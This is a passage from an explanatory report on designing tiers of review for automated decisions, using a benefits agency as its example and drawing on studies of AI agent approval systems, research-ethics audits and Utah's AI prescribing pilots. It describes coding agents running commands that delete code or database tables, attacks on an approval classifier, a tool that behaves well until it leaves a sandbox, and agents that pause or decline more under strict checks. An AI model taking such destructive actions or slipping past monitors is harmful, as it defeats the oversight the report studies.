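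If the two had read independently, these figures would imply that both missed a problem in about nine more applications. The real number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

Experiments on overseeing AI have mostly tested people working alone, so they are little help in choosing the size of a panel. But the overlap suggests having each member read the file and write down concerns before hearing the others. If three caseworkers discuss a file that only one of them has read closely, the agency pays for three people and gets little more than one reading.

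### The power to amend

A reviewer who can only approve or reject will often have to turn down a proposal that could be fixed or let it through with its faults. In 2015, British research ethics committees gave 71% of the applications they considered at full meetings a provisional opinion, which requires the applicant to revise and resubmit, and rejected 5%. They eventually approved 99.9% of the provisional cases.

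The ethics officers could discuss problems with applicants before the meeting, but nobody could amend the application until the committee had reviewed it. Their committees issued provisional opinions at the same rate, 57.3%, before and after the officers started. Finding faults early is of limited use if nobody can correct them, though the unchanged rate doesn't prove that the power to amend would have helped, since in 31 of 100 cases the officer and the applicant never spoke.

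However, reviewers can make good decisions worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better where the people alone were more accurate than the AI. The agency should therefore require a written reason for each amendment a caseworker makes, and measure how often amendments turn out to be right for each type of case. A caseworker who knows that a claimant's seasonal job has ended can probably improve on the software's estimate of income, but one who adjusts a correct calculation because it looks too generous introduces an error.

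### Showing the reviewer what an action does

An AI agent's command may reveal little about its effects. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to delete temporary files and rebuild a program, and the agent proposes the standard command for this. Depending on the project's build file, that command might delete only temporary files, or it might delete the source code and its history. A reviewer cannot tell which from the command alone.

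Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built an approval system called Caper that runs each command before deciding on it.

1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace, which is a sealed container with no network access.
2. It runs the command there, records what happens, and holds the output back from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output, and any reading of passwords or other protected data.
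4. A language model compares the report with the user's task. If it approves, the changes stay. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try something safer.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

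| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the model prevented much of the harm, but only by treating everything as suspect. Predicting the effects reduced harm further but did not improve how the model treated the safe twins, because a prediction left it uncertain. Observing the effects allowed it to distinguish the safe twins from the harmful ones.

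On a separate set of 682 development tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. The fairest comparison kept the agent and the approving model the same and, inside Claude Code, replaced only auto mode's check with Caper's. This lowered harm from 14.8% to 10.0%. But agents safely completed fewer tasks under Caper (48.6%) than without approval (57.4%), mainly because they declined or paused more often.

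The added time and expense were small. A decision took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. The sandbox added roughly half a second to each approved command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one. The cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

These results have important limits. Wu and colleagues designed the hidden-harm tasks themselves, and chose harm that text cannot reveal. Only one safe twin was blocked, so the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.2% to 5.3%. No attacker in the tests tried to fool Caper, for example by writing a tool that behaves well until it leaves the sandbox. A weaker model blocked far fewer safe twins when it had the report, but it also let more harm through, 33.3% compared with 25.5% without the report. The report seems to have made that model less suspicious without improving its judgment.

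Auto mode provides similar evidence. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked it, Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

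All of these approvers were software. People may benefit less, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the commands whose danger was visible in the text. But a short description of consequences at least gives a tired reviewer something concrete to react to. The agency could first run each proposed change on a copy of its payment system. A caseworker would then read "payment falls from $1,240 to $310 on 1 March; rent due 3 March" instead of "recalculated after income update".

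### Plans and single permissions

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. This gap could arise even if they read both equally carefully, so it doesn't show that they review plans better. If they do, that would be a reason to ask them to approve plans instead of actions.

Suppose users reject 80% of faulty proposals and 2% of sound ones, whether they are reading a plan or a command. They would then reject 39% of plans if about 47% of plans were faulty, and 3% of commands if about 1.3% of commands were faulty. Both fault rates are plausible, because a plan is faulty whenever it misunderstands what the user wants, and most commands are routine.

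Rejecting a plan is also easy, because the agent has built nothing yet and can write another in a minute, whereas refusing a command interrupts work in progress. A user who rejects three plans because they use the wrong programming library might still approve a fourth that exposes customers' data. Anthropic could measure how often people notice such dangers by inserting a dangerous step into plans, as it did with permission prompts.

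Plans are still useful for setting limits. Yang and colleagues showed that misses fell sharply once the request stated the rule that an agent would otherwise break, and a plan gives the user a natural occasion to state it. But a plan, like the text of a command, may not reveal everything the command will do. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, the user asked for a database migration, and the project's migration command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it, and anyone approving a plan to "run the migration" would probably have done the same. Caper blocked the command because its report showed the database shrinking by more than a third.

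### When undoing can replace prior review

Reviewing a decision afterwards saves time because most decisions need no correction. It works only if someone notices any errors and can still reverse their effects.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with YoloFS, a system that lets the agent act, then shows it a summary of the changes and leaves it to undo them. On the hidden-harm tasks, the agent undid something in 66 of 102 cases. Of the 36 where it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, more than four times Caper's rate. The same agent was making the mistakes and checking for them, so an independent reviewer might have done better. But no reviewer can take back a password after the agent has sent it to someone else. Caper's rollback can't do that either, so Caper relies on blocking network access until the approver has decided.

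The agency can add undoing to its earlier rule. Let *r* be the share of wrong decisions that someone notices in time, and *d* the share of the harm that reversing them removes. With error rate *p*, harm *h*, catch rate *c* and review cost *k* as before, prior review is still worthwhile when

*p* × *h* × *c* × (1 − *r* × *d*) > *k*

| Prior review | Harm averted per case if nobody can undo errors | Cost | Worthwhile if undoing removes less than |
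|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction, one caseworker | $20 | $15.00 | 25% of the harm |
| Termination, one caseworker | $160 | $15.00 | 91% of the harm |
| Termination, panel instead of one caseworker | $64 extra | $52.50 extra | 18% of the harm |

If half the affected claimants notice a wrong reduction in time, and repayment removes 60% of the harm to them, undoing the reduction removes 30% of the total harm, and prior review is no longer worthwhile. Among claimants who cannot read the letter, however, perhaps one in ten would notice, so undoing the reduction would remove only 6% of the harm, and prior review would be well worth doing. The agency usually doesn't know in advance who these claimants are, which is a good reason to keep reviewing reductions before they take effect.

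The formula assumes that claimants are as likely to notice the errors reviewers catch as the ones reviewers miss. If both groups mostly find the obvious errors, prior review adds less than the table shows. The formula also assumes that the agency can process every correction, which may be false if a faulty rule cuts 5,000 payments overnight.

American constitutional law makes a similar distinction. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before the government stops welfare payments, because a person wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because eligibility for them did not depend on financial need. The Court weighed the interest at stake, the risk of error, the value of further safeguards and the burden on the government,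 factors close to those in the agency's rule.

### The minimum for the lightest tier

The ability to undo a decision can replace prior review only if the lightest tier includes a few things a designer might be tempted to leave out. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a person should be answerable for every consequential action by an AI agent, that the action should stay within what that person delegated, and that people should be able to contest it afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably do all of this. For the agency's renewals, meeting these conditions would require at least the following.

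The review includes a record of the old and new payments, the facts and the version of the rule that the software used, and the official responsible for that rule. When one claimant reports an error, the agency can use this record to search for everyone else the same rule affected, including those who did not complain.

The agency gives the claimant **notice** in plain language of what it decided, why, when the decision takes effect and how to object. Without notice, the right of appeal is of little use.

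The agency should test **a way to undo the decision** before it needs one. Staff should be able to restore the old payment the same day and send any missing money without making the claimant apply again.

The review includes a route of appeal to a caseworker who had no part in the decision and can change it. An appeal that only runs the software again would usually repeat any error.

The last of these takes staff time. If one renewal in 200 leads to an appeal and each appeal takes 20 minutes, the 45 appeals a month need 15 hours. The agency can take these from its 120-hour reserve, but if one renewal in 25 led to an appeal, appeals would use the whole reserve.

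### The agency's three tiers

All three tiers include that minimum. The heavier ones add people, information and powers.

| | Renewals | Reductions | Terminations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Software, with caseworkers auditing at least 180 a month | One caseworker for 20 minutes | Three caseworkers for 90 person-minutes in total |
| Timing | After the renewal takes effect | Before the payment changes | Before the payment stops |
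| What the reviewer sees | Old and new payment, and the facts behind them | Result of a trial run, the document that prompted the cut, and the date the rent is due | The same, plus the claimant's reply and any earlier errors in the case |
| Powers | Correct the payment and report a faulty rule | Approve, amend, question the claimant or send the case to a panel | Approve, amend, question the claimant or reject |

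Before any termination, one caseworker spends 30 minutes checking the documents against a list and trying to reach the claimant. Two others then spend 15 minutes each reading the file, without seeing the first one's conclusion or the software's recommendation. All three discuss the case for ten minutes. The first caseworker has already dealt with missing signatures and wrong dates, so the discussion can focus on whether the reason for the termination is true, how a mistaken termination would affect the household, and whether a smaller reduction would be enough.

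If the claimant has not replied, or the panel's three members still disagree after ten minutes, the agency keeps paying and the panel returns to the case the following week. Another ten minutes of discussion costs $22.50 in staff time. Even if one termination in five needed a second discussion, that would add only ten hours a month.

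## Auditing the tiers and moving cases between them

The benefits agency built its three tiers on estimates of error rates and harm that may be wrong or go out of date. It therefore needs audits that show whether serious cases are reaching the lightest tier, and rules for changing a tier when they are. Few institutions have measured what happens after they lighten review, but the VA, the US veterans' department, audited its research every year before and after American regulators lightened review in 2019.

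### What happened when American regulators lightened review

The revised Common Rule, which took effect on 21 January 2019, added two exempt categories and ended the automatic yearly re-review of studies approved by expedited review. *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections* (Tsan, 2025) compared audits from 107 to 109 VA facilities between 2016 and 2024. Each year, compliance officers checked consent forms and about a third of the active protocols.

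The exempt share of protocols rose from 6.1% to 21.9%, and the share of audited protocols that needed continuing review fell from 83.2% to 46.9%. Tsan also tracked five measures of protection. Serious, unexpected harms related to research and research conducted without board approval showed no significant trend, but the other three measures worsened. Missing or unsigned consent forms rose from 0.03% to 0.12% of those audited, and missing permissions to use health data rose from 0.56% to 0.85%. The number of audited protocols in which researchers continued work during a lapse in board review rose from zero in 2016 to two of 1,501 in 2024. Tsan concluded that the revised rule appeared to reduce protection.

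That conclusion depends heavily on the starting year. Tsan and Puglisi (2023), in *Protecting human subjects participating in research*, used the same audits for 2010 to 2021 and found that none of the five measures had worsened. The rate of missing consent forms was lowest in 2016, the year Tsan's later comparison begins. This table pools the published counts into three-year periods and gives rates per 10,000.

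| Measure | 2013–15 | 2016–18 | 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing consent forms | 10.4 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Missing permissions to use health data | 99 | 63 | 85 |
| Protocols continued during a lapse in review | 21 (no data for 2015) | 3 | 14 |
| Serious, unexpected research-related harms, per 10,000 protocols | 73 | 61 | 64 |

Protection declined compared with the three years before the rule, but all four rates were still lower than in 2013–15. The rate of missing consent had also begun to rise before the rule took effect, reaching 10.3 per 10,000 in 2018. It was 11.7 in 2024, and chance could easily explain the difference.

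The pandemic also makes it harder to isolate the revised rule's effect. Missing consent jumped to 39 per 10,000 in 2021 and fell to 6 in 2022, while the share of protocols under the rule grew steadily from 29% in 2020 to 77% in 2024. In 2022, when the rule already covered 61% of protocols, the rate of missing consent was lower than in 2018. Tsan argues that the rule must be largely responsible because the measures were still worse after the pandemic had come under control, but missing consent did not follow the growth in the rule's coverage.

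There was no comparison group either. Regulators could have created one by introducing the rule a year later at half of the institutions, chosen at random. Even without a staggered start, auditors could have removed much of the pandemic's effect by comparing protocols under the old and new rules in the same year, but Tsan's tables do not separate the two sets of protocols.

The mix of studies also changed. Suppose auditors check for 30,000 consent forms from simple surveys, of which one in 10,000 is missing, and 50,000 from complex trials, of which 12 in 10,000 are missing. The overall rate is 7.9 per 10,000. If the surveys become exempt and drop out of the audit, the rate rises to 12, even though trial forms go missing no more often than before.

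Three published reviews of the study raise some of these objections. Rosenfeld (2025) points to the small number of incidents, the large swings between years and the lack of a mechanism. Rosenfeld also suggests that another part of the reform, a single board for multi-site studies, may have shifted work from ethics staff to research teams. Meeder (2025) asks whether anyone outside the VA accepts the five measures, and doubts that the burden fell as much as it seems, since some institutions replaced continuing review with their own check-ins. Al-hussaniy (2026) also finds the conclusion somewhat overstated. In the final version, which appeared after the first two reviews, Tsan makes the argument about the pandemic and suggests that confusion over the new requirements distracted researchers. Tsan appears not to have published a separate reply.

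The data do not show that lighter review was harmless, because the 95% confidence interval for the change in serious harms between 2016–18 and 2022–24 runs from about a quarter fewer to nearly half more. The measures are also poorly suited to studies that became exempt, which generally have no required consent form to lose and no continuing review to lapse.

In about 31,000 protocol checks over nine years, the audits found only one study conducted without required approval. Yet in the smaller VA sample described earlier, ten of 60 protocols treated as exempt had needed board review. The yearly audits probably did not test whether exempt studies qualified for exemption. Tsan and Puglisi recognise this gap and recommend periodic checks. Many institutions may know even less. Tsan told Kusterbeck, a medical reporter, that most do not audit at all and assume everything is fine.

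### Random samples of the lightest tier

The benefits agency can test its lightest tier. Each month, someone who had no part in sorting the cases draws 180 renewals at random after they have taken effect. A caseworker reads each file without seeing its original tier and assigns one from the written criteria. If the criteria require a heavier tier, the case was misfiled.

If *m* is the share of renewals that are misfiled and *n* is the number audited,

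chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

If 1% of renewals are misfiled, the agency has an 84% chance (1 − 0.99^180) of finding at least one by auditing 180. In about one month in six, it would find none even though 90 renewals were in the wrong tier.

If the audit finds no misfiled cases, the agency can still calculate a 95% upper bound on the misfiling rate. This is the rate at which a sample of that size would have only a 5% chance of containing no misfiled cases. It is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of cases audited, so for 180 audits it is about 1.7%, or 150 of the 9,000 renewals.

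| Renewals audited | Chance of finding one if 1% are misfiled | Chance of finding one if 0.1% are misfiled | Upper bound if none is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45% | 6% | 4.9% (440 a month) |
| 180 | 84% | 16% | 1.7% (150 a month) |
| 900 | Over 99% | 59% | 0.33% (30 a month) |
| 2,160 (180 a month for a year) | Over 99% | 88% | 0.14% (12 a month) |

The last row assumes that the rate stays the same all year. If the agency installs new software in June, the audits from January to May don't measure the rate under the new software.

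Finding a misfiled case is more useful for locating a fault than for measuring how often it occurs. Two misfiled cases in a sample of 180 give an estimated rate of 1.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 4%. The agency should find the rule that misplaced the two cases and check every other renewal that rule handled. That search might find 80 more cases in an afternoon, while random auditing would take years to find them all.

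These calculations also assume that caseworkers recognise every misfiled case. If they recognise only 80% of them, the chance of finding one falls from 84% to 76%, and the upper bound rises to about 2.1%. The agency cannot learn this rate from the random sample, because it does not know which cases its caseworkers missed.

### Cases with known answers

The agency can measure that rate by adding invented files to the audit after agreeing on the correct tier for each. The GAO's fake device study and Anthropic's altered permission prompts were tests of this kind.

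Suppose the agency adds 20 misfiled cases to each month's audit, which adds three hours and 20 minutes of work for caseworkers. If they recognise 16, their estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. After a year at the same rate, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. The agency can also run hundreds of seeded cases through its sorting software in a test copy of the payment system. This takes almost no staff time once somebody has written the cases.

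Seeded cases are especially useful for rare dangers. A random sample might go years without including a termination labelled as a renewal, but the agency can write 50 of them this week, with different causes and wording. It cannot use them to estimate how often such errors occur, since it chose the number itself. They also will not reveal a type of error that their writer did not think of.

Caseworkers should know that the agency seeds invented cases, but not which cases are invented. The seeded files need to look ordinary, because if every seeded claimant has a birthday on 1 January, caseworkers will soon recognise the test. The agency must also keep the files out of the live system, so that nobody sends money to an invented person or, worse, copies a seeded termination into a real claimant's record.

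### Tracing harms back to their tier

An audit can also start from the harm. Whenever the agency restores a payment, loses an appeal or learns of an eviction, it checks which tier the decision went through and whether that tier was the right one.

Complaints are most useful for catching rare, serious errors, which random sampling is likely to miss. Suppose the software mislabels one termination a month as a renewal. If the agency audits 180 of 9,000 renewals, each mislabeled case has a 2% chance of being sampled, so the agency has only a 22% chance of finding any of the year's 12. But the affected households have lost their whole income, so they have a strong reason to complain. If each has an independent 50% chance of complaining, the chance that at least one does is above 99.9%.

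The method is much weaker for errors that people cannot contest or do not notice, such as a loss of $5 a month. Someone cut off by mistake may simply apply again instead of complaining, so the agency can also search for new applications from people whose payments stopped within the past 60 days.

The agency should also be careful when it compares counts of harm across tiers. Panels handle nearly all terminations, so if the agency traces 20 wrongful terminations to panels and two to the renewals tier, the panels are not necessarily doing badly. The agency should look into the two first, because no termination should have been in the renewals tier.

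### Utah's staged pilots

An audit matters only if its results can change a tier. Utah has rules for using audit results to change the tier of AI that prescribes medicines. In October 2026, it approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI issues new prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A year earlier, it had agreed to a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions.

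ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages of the acne pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* differs from that account in several details. The last column comes from the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

| Stage | Acne pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology | Acne and similar pilots, according to the state | Renewal pilot, original agreement |
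|---|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription goes out | A physician, for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians, for every prescription | A physician, for the first 250 patients |
| Review of every prescription afterwards | Daily, up to 500 patients | Weekly | For the next 1,000 patients |
| Review of a sample | Weekly | Monthly, at least 10% | Monthly, 5–10% |

According to the state, a pilot can leave the first stage only after physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that makes the AI block a patient or refer them to a person, for example if the patient is pregnant or under 18. A first stage of 100 patients could hardly supply hundreds of cases, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

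### What 100 clean cases can show

Suppose a physician reads the AI's prescriptions for the first 100 acne patients and would not change any of them. The 95% upper bound on the AI's error rate is then about 3%. This is useful evidence about common mistakes, because an AI that chose the wrong cream for one patient in ten would have almost no chance of getting 100 cases in a row right.

The same record is nearly worthless as evidence about rare, serious errors.

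| Clean cases in a row | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of this record if one case in 1,000 has a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

For acne creams this may be acceptable. Most mistakes would cause irritation or delay better treatment, and the pilot excludes oral medicines and severe acne. The serious dangers are mainly to patients whom the hard stops should exclude, and 100 ordinary cases barely test the hard stops. If two of the 100 people should trigger one, an AI that recognises such people 80% of the time has a 64% chance of catching both. The state could test the hard stops much better with several hundred invented patients.

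In a small sample, an AI can also easily pass a 95% agreement threshold by luck. If physicians would agree with it on 92% of all cases, it would still have about an 18% chance of reaching agreement on 95 out of 100 sampled cases.

The way a company counts agreement can matter even more. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first disagreed, and overall at least one physician approved 97% of the recommendations. Only the second figure meets the 95% standard for newer pilots, but under this method a second opinion could raise the agreement rate and never lower it.

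The 91% may still be respectable. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, says that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two physicians reading independently agree only 91% of the time, a 95% threshold partly measures how readily physicians accept an answer they have already seen. A fairer test would have two physicians decide every case without seeing the AI's recommendation, then compare how often the AI agrees with each of them to how often they agree with each other.

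Evidence also has to cover the cases that will get lighter review. The consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) to treating prescription renewals as low-risk, because a patient may need laboratory tests or have developed side effects. Spread across the 191 drugs on Doctronic's list, 250 renewals would average 1.3 per drug. Utah has since removed two drugs from the list and changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the state's approval.

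The stricter rule makes progress slow. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which cites the broadcaster KUER. At that pace, ten groups of medicines would need more than three years to reach 250 completed renewals each, but a pilot can last at most three years, even with both extensions. The state may have to accept that some groups never leave full review, which seems better than combining their results with those of other drugs.

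### Rules for moving a class of decisions

The benefits agency can adapt Utah's approach. The agency's rules cover whole classes of decisions, but caseworkers can escalate a single case when they see a reason.

| Change | Trigger | Evidence required | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a lighter tier | A department or caseworker proposes it | A sample large enough to show that review costs more than it averts, and seeded tests of the dangerous cases | 12 months, or until the software, the rules or the claimants change |
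| To a heavier tier | Five misfiled cases in a month's 180 audits, or one payment wrongly stopped | None beyond the trigger | Until the agency has corrected the cause and a fresh sample passes |

Moving cases to lighter review should require strong evidence. Suppose a department proposes that reductions based on employers' payroll records, about 200 a month, no longer need a caseworker. The agency estimates that reviewing reductions is worthwhile only when more than 3% are wrong, so the department must show that the error rate is below 3%.

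The ordinary review records would make the class look safer than it is. Caseworkers catch half the errors, so a true rate of 4% would appear as 2%. Panels catch 70%, so a true rate of 3% would appear as 2.1%. The agency could let the class move if panels check 142 of these reductions and find no errors, or check 225 and find at most one. Under either plan, a class with a true error rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of passing. The larger sample is less likely to reject a good class, since one with a true error rate of 1% would pass 53% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller sample.

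The agency must choose one plan before it starts. If it checks 142 cases, finds an error and then decides to continue to 225, it gives a class with too many errors a second chance to pass. The larger plan takes about 340 hours, or 28 a month over a year, and moving the class would save 67 hours a month. A backlog is a good reason to start such a test, but it doesn't show that the cases are safe.

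After the change, the agency could still audit one in four of these reductions for six months, which would take about eight hours a month. The usual rate of one in 50 would cover only four files a month, too few to notice a problem.

Heavier review should begin on much weaker evidence, because a temporary increase in review usually does less harm than leaving a fault in place. If 1% of renewals are normally misfiled, a trigger of five or more misfiled renewals in a month's 180 audits will go off by chance about once every two years. If the rate rises to 4%, the trigger has an 85% chance of going off in the first month. A slower rise might take several months to detect, so the agency should also watch the running total.

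In Utah, a severe adverse event or critical system failure pauses the AI's independent prescribing, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. Such a rule needs spare reviewers. If physicians have been reading 10% of prescriptions, their work suddenly increases tenfold, and if they cannot keep up, they must stop issuing prescriptions or approve them without proper attention. The benefits agency could not spend the 3,000 hours needed to give all 9,000 renewals single review, but it could spend 100 hours reviewing the 300 that a faulty rule handled. If it suspected a wider fault, it could pay the other claimants at their old rate.

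**Expiry dates** keep an old test from justifying lighter review indefinitely. Utah's agreements last up to 12 months, and the state can grant at most two extensions of a year each. Most importantly for the agency, a class should return to the heavier tier by default if nobody presents fresh evidence by the deadline, so that the department that benefits from lighter review has to justify it.

A change to the software should end the permission early. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of "scope creep", in which vendors make significant changes to a tool after its approval without the same scrutiny, as TechTarget reports. This could happen in the renewal pilot, where physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. That might well help patients, but the physicians' agreement rate applies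 to the more cautious version. The new version would approve cases that the old one had sent to a person, and it would have no record on those cases. Utah could again require physicians to approve them in advance, while renewals that both versions would approve continue under lighter review.

Someone with nothing to gain from a change should decide whether to make it. In Utah, the company can propose benchmarks, but the state must approve them, and it publishes the agreement. Consulting critics before launch also helps. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) responds to a letter signed by 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board. The board had asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot immediately and said it had learned of the pilot only once it was live. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board to discuss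 proposals before approval. The agency could similarly show claimants' representatives the sample, the errors and the proposed expiry date before it stops reviewing a class of reductions.
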